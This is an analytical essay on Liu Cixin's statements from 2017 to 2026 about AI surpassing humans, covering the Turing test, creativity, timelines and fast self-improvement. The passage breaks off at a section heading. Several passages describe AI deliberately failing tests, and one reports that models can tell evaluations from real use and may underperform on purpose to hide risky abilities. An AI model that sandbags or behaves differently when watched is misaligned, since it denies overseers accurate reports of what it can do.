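# Liu Cixin on whether AI will surpass human intelligence

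## Who Liu Cixin is and what he counted as real machine intelligence in 2018

Liu Cixin (born 1963) is a Chinese science fiction writer best known for *The Three-Body Problem*, a novel in which humanity learns that a far more advanced alien civilisation means to invade Earth. Since 2018 he has repeatedly spoken in public about artificial intelligence (AI) and whether machines will surpass people, meaning become more intelligent in general and not only at a single task such as writing or the board game Go. He is not an AI researcher, but interviewers keep asking him the question, presumably because his books are about what happens to a civilisation when something stronger appears.

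Liu started work at the Niangziguan power plant in Shanxi province at 22, as Yang and Zhu report in *Sci-fi author finds productive forces a 'shocking leap'* (2024). He became a senior engineer there, and his first published story, "Whale Song", came out in June 1999, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Liu Cixin*. The magazine *Science Fiction World* began serialising *The Three-Body Problem* in May 2006, according to UBC Wiki's *The Three Body Problems* (2022). In 2015 the book became the first translated novel to win the Hugo Award for best novel, one of the main prizes in science fiction.

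Liu's fame brought him several posts close to the technology business. In March 2015 the internet company Tencent made him its "mobile game imagination architect", as Xing reported in *Sci-fi writer now imaginative gamer* (2015). By October 2018 he was "chief imagination officer" of the investment firm IDG Capital. In July 2021 SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company known for face recognition, named him director of its Science Fiction Planet Research Center, according to South China Morning Post's *AI unicorn SenseTime appoints Three-Body Problem author Liu Cixin as director* (2021). At the company's announcement he called AI "an accelerator of the imagination". In March 2026 he appeared on a panel as head of a Beijing institute for science fiction and future technology. In the published transcript, Mi, Liu and colleagues (2026), *现实的引力与想象的边界*, the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan asked why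 he had so little to do with academics. Liu answered that it was the academics who had nothing to do with him, and that science fiction falls short of science in rigour and even in imagination.

He has been just as modest about prediction. On a tour of Germany in October 2018, audiences kept asking him whether he believed in the dark universe of his novels. Wang, his interpreter, recorded his answer in *Sci-Fi Phenom Liu Cixin on Fame, Morality and the Future*. Liu said that science fiction is not futurology and that its writers arrange different possibilities. He described *The Three-Body Problem* as one possibility among many, and one of the darkest. When a bookseller asked whether the book was then a game of the mind and not a world view, Liu accepted the word "game" as "very accurate". That disclaimer fits his novels better than his remarks on stage, because telling an audience that a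 technology is still far off is an ordinary claim about the world, which can turn out to be wrong.

Liu's views on AI mostly have to be pieced together from forum talks, livestreams and interviews, and the published versions vary in how close they are to his words. The 2026 transcript is edited but gives each speaker's turns in order. *To Reach the Pure Realm of the Imaginary* is a shortened version of an interview Plotz conducted through a simultaneous interpreter at Brandeis University in 2019. Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025) is further still from his words, because it is one state outlet's account of an interview by another, the broadcaster CCTV. A report like that is decent evidence that Liu said something of the kind, but it is poor evidence of his exact wording and no evidence of what the editors left out.

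### The talk to IDG Capital

Liu described his early view of machine intelligence at a private IDG Capital event in October 2018. Lin Di, a reporter for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, made the talk public in a 31 October story, *科幻作家刘慈欣:AI何时控制人类?已悄悄开始了* (林, 2018). Long passages are written in Liu's first person, often without quotation marks, and one sentence has its subject added in parentheses. The story is probably more reliable for the gist of what Liu said than for his exact words.

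Liu began with the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to work out which is which. In Liu's version, a machine passes if more than 30 percent of the judges cannot tell. Turing set no such pass mark. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the figure comes from his forecast that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. In his actual test, judges first play the game with a man who pretends to be a woman, then with a machine that pretends to be human, and the machine does well if they are wrong as often as they were with the man. The organisers of a 2014 event treated the forecast as a pass mark and announced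 that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. Liu may have had that announcement in mind when he remarked that some people thought many machines had already passed.

He did not agree with those people, although it is not quite clear from Lin's text whether he doubted that machines had passed the Turing test or that passing it meant anything. He then said that a truly intelligent machine would be one that could pass the test but pretended that it could not, which suggests the second reading.

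His other example was AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and in May 2017, at a summit in Wuzhen, China, it beat Ke Jie, the world's number one player. Liu was unimpressed by what many people took as a landmark. He said AlphaGo naturally won, because winning at Go was what it did best. Real artificial intelligence, he said, would lose to Ke Jie, fly into a rage, pick up the board and hit him over the head with it. He concluded that AI was still a long way from that.

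### What the two tests pick out

Taken literally, neither idea works as a test. A judge cannot distinguish a machine that pretends to fail the Turing test from one that really fails, so no Turing test result could show that a machine had met Liu's standard. That would take other evidence, such as a look at the machine's internal workings or a record of how it performs when it believes nobody is testing it. The Go example would exclude many intelligent people, since presumably almost no one who has lost to Ke Jie has hit him.

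A joke at an investors' gathering shouldn't be held to that standard, though, and this one has a point. To fail on purpose, a machine must be able to pass the test, realise that someone is testing it, foresee what people will do with the result, and prefer one outcome to another. It therefore needs a motive as well as skill. The furious Go player loses, so it needs hardly any skill, but it must mind losing and respond in a way that the rules of Go don't include.

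Liu was asking for a machine with a will of its own and, in the second case, a temper. A machine could be good at solving problems without either. If it out-reasoned every scientist in every field, but did so calmly, on request and without hiding anything, it would have surpassed people at reasoning by any ordinary meaning of the words and still fail both of Liu's tests. A much less intelligent machine that lost its temper would do better on the second test.

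In Liu's defense, a machine that wants nothing may never set itself a problem, and a mind that never does so lacks part of what people mean by intelligence. But a human user can supply the goal, and then most of the practical consequences of superior reasoning follow whether or not the machine cares. Liu partly conceded this in the same talk, when he described two developments that don't require a machine capable of anger. He suggested that AI might already have quietly begun to control people, much as wheat once did, and he found it frightening that machines were taking over data analysis in scientific research.

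Liu's own remarks also raise an objection to his two tests for machine intelligence. He told the same audience that an ant would see no sign of intelligence in a human being, yet both tests rely on recognisably human vices.

His complaint about AlphaGo contains a better argument, one that does not depend on rage. A program that does the one thing its makers built it for shows little about intelligence in general. That was fair to say of a Go program, but it is harder to say of large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce language and can discuss almost any subject a judge raises.

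### Language models take the Turing test

Those models have since taken the test under controlled conditions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose which one was human. The 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from the online platform Prolific who took part played 1,023 games. Some models got only a basic instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. They later ran 396 more games with new participants, fixed the length at 15 minutes, and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI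 had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

| Machine | Judge chose it as the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A judge guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than that, so they took it for the human more often than they did the actual humans. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without the persona would also pass by the lower 30 percent threshold that Liu quoted in 2018.

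The machine did much worse when Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions exactly, with no time limit. Their judges spotted it in 36 of 37 games, whereas in the comparison game, where a man posed as a woman, judges were right only 16 times out of 37. The machine seems more likely to have failed because the model, GPT-4-Turbo, was already old and had been told to answer in formal language than because the judges had unlimited time. The researchers suggest that short time limits explain the earlier passes, which looks doubtful because their own games with the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, close to the 15 minutes at which GPT-5 passed, and they found no significant effect of length on accuracy. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit but used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They ran the test in Finnish and expected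 the model to fail, because it had presumably seen far less Finnish than English. Across 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 exchanges where they gave this reason.

The evidence favours Liu's view that the test itself is weak. Only 12 percent of games in the American study included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges mostly made small talk and went by style, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence.

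A modern model therefore has to hide some of what it can do to pass the Turing test, which is close to Liu's first criterion. The Finnish experiment comes closest. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions for the game, and it wrote that the aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person, who might forget details or answer evasively. The model came up with the tactic of playing dumb, but the researchers set the goal, whereas Liu's machine would have had a reason of its own. Outside the Turing test, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how such a model may underperform on purpose to conceal a risky ability.

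### From "far off" to a crisis worth preparing for

Liu soon departed from his October definition. On 8 November 2018, in his Clarke Award speech, *刘慈欣克拉克奖获奖感言* (2018), he described a future in which AI has more than human intelligence and imagination is perhaps the only advantage people have left. There he treated intelligence as an amount that a machine can have more of, and did not mention temper.

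He used the word the same way in an interview about the Covid-19 pandemic with Okuma Yuichiro of Kyodo News (Okuma 2021, *Humanity, Crisis, and Changes*). The interview appeared in Chinese on 1 March 2021 and in English four days later in the journal *Chinese Literature Today*. Liu thought that three decades of peace and growth had given people the illusion that the world would stay stable, when history can change direction at any moment. He therefore thought people should anticipate possible crises. His first example was a breakthrough that makes AI smarter than humans, and his second was medicine that lets people live forever. He didn't say when either might happen or how likely they were. He complained that no person or country was really thinking such things through, except sometimes in science fiction.

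## Whether humans keep any ability that machines cannot have

In his November 2018 speech accepting the Clarke Award for Imagination in Service to Society, Liu (2018) said that imagination was perhaps people's last advantage over AI, and called it an ability that seems fit only for a god. He hedged his claim about imagination, but took it for granted that machines would surpass people.

Liu borrowed his one argument from a historian he did not name, presumably Yuval Noah Harari. It holds that humans outdid other species and built civilisations mainly because they can imagine things that do not exist. That may explain how people got ahead of other animals, but not why a machine couldn't imagine such things too. Taken literally, this definition of imagination already covers a program that makes up a passable story about a dragon. Liu was accepting a prize for imagination, which probably explains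 his remark better than the argument does. For imagination to remain a human advantage, it has to mean something more demanding, such as having ideas that are both new and good.

### ChatGPT and the argument from neurons

On a livestream on 31 May 2023, Liu told Yu Minhong, the founder of the education company New Oriental, that he had used ChatGPT for one or two of his speeches because he was short of time before that week's China Science Fiction Convention, according to Global Times' *Chinese Hugo Award winner praises ChatGPT’s high level speech writing* (2023). Silicon UK's *Sci-Fi Author Liu Cixin ‘Used ChatGPT’ To Write Speech* quotes him as saying the chatbot "did very well". He expected it to replace people in some desk jobs before long, but told Yu that its influence "won't result in AI-ruled humans", in Quin's translation from *Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, author of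 The Three-Body Problem, uses ChatGPT*.

A convention speech is a fairly easy test for AI, because nobody expects new ideas in ceremonial prose such as speeches and tributes. The Nobel laureate Mo Yan had made a similar confession two weeks earlier, which Global Times also reported. After struggling for days with a tribute to his fellow novelist Yu Hua, Mo had asked a doctoral student to try ChatGPT. Given a few keywords, it produced more than 1,000 words in a Shakespearean style. The two episodes were good evidence that machines could now write fluently, but they gave Liu little evidence about imagination.

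He made a more ambitious claim at the convention itself, where he spoke about "the thoughts and souls of artificial intelligence". He argued that people are merely consoling themselves when they say that AI lacks human soul and feeling. Only a paraphrase of the talk reached English readers. The reporters also didn't identify the speeches that ChatGPT had helped with, so this may even have been one of them. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

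1. Human thoughts and feelings emerge from a vast number of connected neurons. Emergence means that a complex system has properties which none of its parts has alone: no single neuron is sad.
2. Thought and feeling therefore depend on the complexity of the system, and need no separate soul.
3. A machine could become complex enough too.
4. So a machine might one day have something like a mind or a soul.

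Liu claimed only that this was "not impossible", and the argument is good enough to support that modest conclusion. Anyone who thinks machines can't feel because they are only circuits has to explain how brains can feel when they are only cells. The argument won't persuade someone who believes in an immaterial soul, because they will reject its first step, but it removes a common reason for thinking that machine minds are impossible.

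The second step is the weak one. A brain is complex, but it also consists of living cells, responds to hormones and has a body to keep alive, and any of these might matter to feeling. The Earth's weather is enormously complex too and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. A machine would therefore need the right kind of complexity, and no one can yet say what kind that is. Liu more or less granted this in March 2026, at the panel that 米 and colleagues transcribed, when he said that brain science was still at a very early stage and that people knew little about how the brain produces consciousness, or even how it forms memories. He was explaining why he doubted that people would soon link their brains directly, but the point also counts against his own argument. It gives the other side little support, though, because a person who can't say what produces feeling in a brain is in a poor position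 to say that a machine will never have it.

The argument also leaves open whether any existing system feels anything. In the summer of 2023, 19 computer scientists and philosophers published an 88-page report on the subject, which Pollan (2026), in *人工智能真的永远不会有意识?*, described as a turning point in the debate. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious and that there were no obvious barriers to building one that was. Liu had said something similar at the convention, based on much less research. Lin Zuoquan (2025), a professor at Peking University, still called consciousness an unsolved riddle in *人工意识*. He wrote that experts generally believed chatbots were not conscious, while the public, according to some sample surveys, generally believed they were.

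Whether a machine feels is a separate question from whether it can do what people do. Liu said at the time that AI with enough computing power and data could simulate human thought and emotion, and could write what readers and the market wanted. A simulation would be enough to put a novelist out of work. But in October 2018 Liu had treated feeling as part of real artificial intelligence, saying that it would get angry when it lost at Go. By June 2023 he thought that a sufficiently complex machine might have such feelings.

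### Art goes first

Liu soon stopped treating imagination as an exception too. At a science fiction convention in Shanghai in late September 2023, someone asked him whether machines would eventually replace people even in the arts. *Humanity's quest must continue through creativity* (Yang, 2023) reports that he called this a natural trend and asked people to consider calmly that AI might inherit human creativity and then make better art than theirs. He said people used to think art would be the last thing machines replaced, but it was now the first. Supposedly low-skilled work was proving harder to replace, he said, because the hardware was not good enough.

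He named one thing that machines could not replace, "our enjoyment of life". This is an odd choice, because enjoyment isn't an ability that anyone can be better or worse at in the relevant sense. If machines can develop feelings, as he had argued that June, they can presumably enjoy things too. The remark makes more sense if he meant that no other human or machine can enjoy a person's life for them. That would remain true however far machines surpassed humans.

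The novelist Tang Fei, whom Yang quoted in the same article, offered a more serious defence of human art. She thinks creation comes from a deep impulse and from the urgency to survive, which AI can never replace because it has no such impulse and does not die. She may well be right about why people write, but it is less clear that readers could tell human writing from AI writing, since language models learn from the work of many authors who expected to die.

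Many people doubt that AI can create anything because they think it only rearranges what people have already written. Liu used to agree that systems such as DeepSeek, the Chinese language model that became famous in early 2025, merely recombined huge amounts of data and so often lacked emotion and experience of life. But in March 2025 he said he had come to realise that the cognitive gap between humans and AI was smaller than people might think, according to Global Times, citing the Chinese news site thecover.cn. He urged fellow writers to "stop comforting ourselves", much as he had in 2023.

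This view is compatible with Liu's earlier dismissal of talk about AI's missing soul as self-consolation, nearly two years before. That 2023 argument was about what a complex enough machine might become, and one can accept it while thinking that the machines of the day only shuffle text.

It is also unclear whether Liu had come to think that machines do more than recombine old material or that people do little else. The second idea is hard to dismiss, because human writers also work from what they have read and seen, and a combination can be new even when every part of it is old. A definition of real creativity that excluded recombination would also exclude most Hugo winners, including *The Three-Body Problem*, which combines an unsolved problem in celestial mechanics with an alien invasion and the Cultural Revolution.

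Liu went on refusing to use AI for his own fiction. According to Xinhua's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025), he told a forum in Beijing in December 2024 that he didn't intend to include AI's writing in his works, "at least for now". Three months later he said that a writer's greatest joy lies in independent, personal creation. That is a good reason to write one's own books even if a machine writes better ones.

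### Wholly original ideas

By 2026 the ability Liu still reserved for people was much narrower than imagination. He told the newspaper *People's Daily* that he used AI mainly as a more powerful search engine and spent most of his working time looking for story ideas. Chen (2026), in *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣*, quoted him as saying that AI could not yet help with ideas that are first-rate and unprecedented. The English version, People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), words this as a statement that AI "still falls short in generating genuinely original, paradigm-shifting ideas". This is closer to a verdict on the technology than the Chinese sentence, which is a writer's remark about his tools. Both versions are about the present, and neither mentions a permanent barrier. By his own account, Liu had never used AI to write fiction.

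Liu gave the interview during the Galaxy Awards, a Chinese science fiction prize, which ended on 11 September according to *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer* (Li, 2026). OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, after the interview but before the Chinese text appeared on 10 October.

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. It is about a kind of puzzle in which a solver must colour many points, and each rule links two points so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. In some of these puzzles a solver can satisfy almost all the rules at once, and in others hardly any. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a very large class of difficult problems turns out to be easy. The conjecture implies that even slightly improving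 on the standard approximations is NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems.

The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

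The English version of Liu's remark, read as a general claim about original ideas, was out of date before it appeared. Specialists had looked for a proof of the conjecture for more than twenty years, and the proof that AI found uses something new to them. One could still call that recombination, but only in a sense that also covers the work of human mathematicians.

Liu ranks science above science fiction in imagination, which makes the exception harder to defend. He added at the March panel that the ideas readers admire in the genre are ones scientists were playing with a hundred years ago. If scientists need more imagination than novelists, and mathematicians count as scientists, then a new construction in mathematics should be harder to come up with than a new premise for a story.

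A proof and a story idea differ in ways that could support the narrower, Chinese version of his remark. Khot had stated the conjecture 24 years earlier, so the AI had an exact statement to prove, while a novelist has to find the question too. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan made a related complaint at the same panel, saying that AI had brought science steady progress but no leap like Einstein's flash of inspiration. The autumn's proofs are only a partial answer to this, since Einstein also changed which questions physicists asked. Liu himself distinguished answers from questions on 14 November 2026, at the opening of a science fiction week in Chengdu. He said that an answer can solve a problem, while a good question may open up a world, as reported by Lu (2026) in *刘慈欣：保护想象力，要允许一个想法走在用途前面*. He was talking about human curiosity, not AI.

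The other difference is that a program can check proofs but not story ideas. A system that writes proofs can make thousands of attempts and discard the ones that fail the check. With story ideas, Liu remarked in Chengdu, people often need a long time to learn what an idea is really worth. Sales are not a reliable measure either. He told *People's Daily* that a book's success is its content multiplied by its luck, so if either is zero, the result is zero. AI developers therefore have less to train their systems on for story ideas. For the same reason, it is hard to rule out that AI has already produced a great one that remains unread in someone's chat history.

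The rest is mostly other writers' opinions. Baoshu, who has also won a Galaxy Award, said that AI can produce mediocre science fiction but can hardly help people write anything better (Chen, 2026, *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*). Chen Qiufan, another winner, finds AI's stories "too smooth" because literature needs "friction". Both writers know the genre well but have a stake in the answer. A fairer test would have editors rank story ideas without knowing which ones came from a machine.

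### Human values

Between 2018 and 2026, Liu became less confident about what people would keep, but not more confident that machines would surpass them. If anything, he sounded surer of that in 2018 than in April 2024, when he said that AI's intelligence "may" approach or even surpass that of humans in the long term, as paraphrased in Global Times' *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity’s future with AI* (2024).

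He did add one exception in 2026, when *People's Daily* asked whether AI would take the jobs of humanities graduates. He said the humanities might become more important as machines took over most other work, because only the humanities could judge the basic value of human existence and life. If he meant that no machine could reason about values, his argument from neurons counts against him, and language models already write about ethics at length. He may instead have meant that people must decide for themselves what they live for, however intelligent the machines advising them are. He made a similar point about space travel in the same interview, accepting that robots and AI could do the exploring but saying that a human being's arrival somewhere would still have a meaning of its own.

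## How soon and how fast he expects machines to overtake people

Liu has guessed several times how many years it might take AI to write good novels or make films. He has been vaguer about when machines might surpass people overall, mostly using phrases such as "far off" and "in the long term".

AI makes hardly any progress in Liu's best-known books. In *The Dark Forest*, the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*, people two centuries from now have perpetual motion machines and synthetic food, but their AI still can't handle personal finances. Li Sikun (2017) recalled that passage in *听刘慈欣郝景芳畅想AI时代*, a report on an online conversation between Liu and another Hugo winner, Hao Jingfang, on 17 November 2017. Liu told Hao that the media had greatly exaggerated AI's short-term effects, and that strong AI, meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, was still extremely far away.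 But he thought people might be underestimating the long-term effects, and said that in the distant future AI could copy almost everything unique to humans.

He started giving numbers at a forum in December 2024, as China Daily reported:

| When he spoke | What AI might do | When it might happen | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Match or exceed human intelligence | Extremely far off | Li Sikun |
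| October 2018 | Show "real" intelligence | A long way off | Lin Di |
| April 2024 | Approach or surpass human intelligence | "In the long term" | Global Times |
| December 2024 | Have strong writing ability | Five to 10 years | China Daily |
| March 2025 | Replace science fiction writers | 10 or 20 years | Global Times |
| March 2026 | Turn the text of *The Three-Body Problem* into a polished film within half an hour | 10 or 20 years, perhaps soon | 米 and colleagues |
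| September 2026, published in October | Write better in five minutes than a person does in five months | Not a worry yet, "but what about 10 years from now?" | People's Daily |

Every number in the table is about writing or film. His estimates also don't get shorter as AI improves. Counted from the day he spoke, strong writing ability would arrive between 2029 and 2034, the replacement of science fiction writers between 2035 and 2045, and the five-minute novel perhaps around 2036. These are different feats, so the dates don't contradict each other, but he gave no reasoning for any of them. Ten years is also a natural estimate for something that seems neither imminent nor remote. At the March 2026 panel, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, made a bolder guess that AI would upend the software industry within two years.

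*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for something closer to AI surpassing people in general. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

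Liu's numbers are compatible with those dates. Writing novels is a mainly non-physical occupation, so AI can't reach the institute's milestone until it writes better than most professional novelists. The date depends on the last occupation in which AI overtakes people, and Liu expects art to be among the first. The forecast dates may also be too late. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) and found that experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had done even worse.

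### A train that does not stop

Liu has been much more definite about speed. At the March panel, the technology investor Mi Lei suggested that people and AI would evolve together, and Liu replied that people might be saying this to comfort themselves. He said someone had compared AI to a high-speed train that makes no stops. People imagine they will have some time to chase it when it overtakes them, but Liu thought it might pass in an instant and then rapidly pull further ahead.

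He didn't say who had made the comparison. It probably goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the train might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". Liu's version is bleaker because people are trying to keep up with the train, whereas in Bostrom's, human intelligence is a stop on the line.

The comparison implies that machines will spend very little time at about the human level, which could be true even if progress doesn't accelerate. Bostrom argues that the difference between a dull person and a genius looks enormous to people but may be tiny on a scale that includes other animals and possible machines. An AI that improved steadily would then take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range but very little time to pass through it. The gap could keep growing afterwards only if intelligence can go far beyond the smartest humans,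 and no one knows how far it can go.

Machines overtook the best human players quickly in Go and more slowly in chess. Human Go champions won one of five games against AlphaGo, then none of three within 14 months. In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title, could still draw a match with a leading program in 2002. Top chess players and machines were therefore fairly well matched for several years.

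Machines can also overtake people quickly but take decades to replace them. In *The Robot Revolution Will Be the Quietest One*, an essay for The New York Times, Liu (2016) expected people to give up their autonomy "step by step" over decades, as they learned from driverless cars to trust machines. He described a similar handover at the 2026 panel, shortly before he mentioned the train. The two accounts are consistent if the train describes what AI can do and the handover describes what people let it do.

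### "Many cards to play"

Liu sounded calmer when *People's Daily* asked him that autumn how to prepare for a technological singularity. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made the idea famous with an essay reproduced as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Liu had already written about the subject, and *Vzglyad so zvezd* (2024), a Russian collection of his essays, includes one called "The Technological Singularity" and another about waiting for AI to arrive.

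He told the newspaper that he understood the singularity as the point when AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence and changes every existing form of society beyond imagination. But he said this scenario "may be an oversimplification". People's Daily quotes him as saying that even if AI did advance at that speed, humanity "still has many cards to play" and could guard against the harm.

This doesn't fully retract the train comparison. The words "even if" leave open that AI might advance that fast, and he disputes only that people would be helpless. The only options he named were unspecified precautions and the possibility of merging with AI. If AI can overtake people in an instant, people have to take precautions beforehand, when it is hardest to convince anyone that precautions are necessary.

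The English version also leaves out a darker passage from the Chinese text, in which Chen quotes Liu as saying that AI is not currently more intelligent than people. But if AI passed the singularity while people stayed at their current level, Liu says, it would itself become an "alien", and humanity would first have to deal with the question of its own existence.

### What could make it sudden

In an interview with Shipindao, an independent Chinese media channel, Liu said more about how a sudden jump might happen. A venture capital firm published a summary on 7 December 2026 that mixes his remarks with the firm's own explanations (纪源资本 (2026), *刘慈欣谈AI*).

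The firm reports that Liu described three routes to AI: the big-data approach behind today's large language models, symbolic AI, and evolutionary methods. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. For example, a program given the facts that all people die and that Socrates is a person can work out that Socrates will die. Evolutionary methods produce many candidates, vary them and keep the best, as natural selection does. Liu had expected one of these other two routes to break through before big data did. He thought that if one of them now made a major advance and developers combined it with large language models, AI's intelligence might jump further than anyone expected.

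Developers have been combining the routes for some time. Lean, which checked the AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, works by explicit rules, much as symbolic AI does. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program and an evolutionary procedure keeps the versions that score best. The system found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, Google's language model, cutting Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Combining routes clearly works, but a 1 percent gain is far from a jump. Liu's scenario needs a new breakthrough on one of the older routes, and such breakthroughs are hard to predict.

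AlphaEvolve is also a small example of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. According to the summary, Liu thought people should pay attention to this possibility because intelligence could then improve very quickly.

To see why, suppose that one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The next generations then take 6 months, 3 months and so on. The total never reaches 24 months, however many generations there are, so progress that began at an ordinary pace becomes almost instantaneous within two years. If each generation is also twice as hard to improve as the one before, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months. Whether AI overtakes people in an instant therefore depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

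The best public evidence on AI's share of the research comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

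Doubling in seven months is fast, but research itself doesn't necessarily go twice as fast, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and a project that lasts months is more than a string of three-hour tasks. Even if AI instantly did 46 percent of all the work, people would still do the other 54 percent at their usual speed, and research would go only about 1.9 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when AI takes over the last tasks people were doing. This is a better argument for Liu's train than the ones he gave, because it shows how AI could help modestly for years and then suddenly pull away.

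There are signs that progress has already sped up. OpenAI has published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case its own code. Using this record, the evaluation organisation METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown. The speed-up is what one would expect if AI were accelerating AI research, though a few good human ideas could have had the same effect.

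The summary then offers a reason for comfort. People can supply only so much computing power, so AI may at some point struggle to get enough to keep improving, and human "incompetence" would end up protecting humans. The firm doesn't make clear whether this was Liu's idea or its own. In the made-up example, if every generation needed at least four months of computer time, the cycle would speed up to one generation every four months and stay there, which would still be fast but no longer instantaneous.

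How much a chip shortage would slow progress depends on what researchers can achieve without more chips. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. A shortage would not stop progress, because better algorithms get more out of the chips a company already has. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because finding better algorithms requires experiments. A shortage would therefore probably slow the cycle a good deal, but it would be unwise to rely on one when AI companies are spending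 so much to end it.

### The ant on the table

Liu's ant comparison began as a remark about aliens. In the October 2018 talk that Lin Di reported, Liu said the first problem on meeting an alien civilisation would be to tell whether it was intelligent. An ant looking at a person sees a creature that doesn't dig tunnels, protect the queen or catch insects, and spends all day tapping on a rectangular object. Liu thought the gap between people and aliens would be much larger than the gap between ants and people.

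In the *People's Daily* interview he again said that people could hardly judge the intelligence of aliens able to reach Earth, and a few sentences later he called an AI beyond the singularity an alien. The Shipindao summary connects the two ideas by comparing people to an ant on a table. The ant can't judge human intelligence, and people couldn't judge AI once it was far more intelligent than they are.

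If that is right, people might not notice that machines had surpassed them. Liu also could not easily be sure that this hasn't already happened, since an ant would presumably say that humans are no more intelligent than ants. Today's systems still fail at things people can do, which is decent evidence that they have not surpassed people, unless they are failing on purpose, as the ideal machine Liu described in 2018 would.

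The comparison is weaker for AI than for aliens, though. Ants didn't build people and can't set problems for them, whereas AI learns from human writing, answers in human languages and works on tasks that people choose. People can often recognise a good answer they could never have found, just as a beginner at chess can see who won without being able to follow the grandmaster's plan. The proof checker Lean lets mathematicians confirm that a proof is correct even if they don't understand how anyone could have thought of it.

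Other questions have no such check. At the March panel, Zhou asked the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan whether AI was cleverer or more stupid than he was. Zhang said it was much more stupid. In the transcript by 米 and colleagues, he explained that AI was worse than him in the areas he understood and better in the areas he didn't. He could judge its answers properly only where he was still ahead. An expert whom AI has overtaken loses that advantage and may have to wait years to see whether its advice on, say, economic policy was any good.

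People can most easily notice that AI has overtaken them while it is only slightly better than they are, because they can still follow most of its reasoning. If Liu is right about the train, that period will be very short.

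## What being surpassed would mean for humanity

Liu doesn't think a machine has to be more intelligent than people to control them. In October 2018 he told the IDG Capital audience that real machine intelligence was a long way off but that AI might already have begun to take control.

### Wheat and the road of no return

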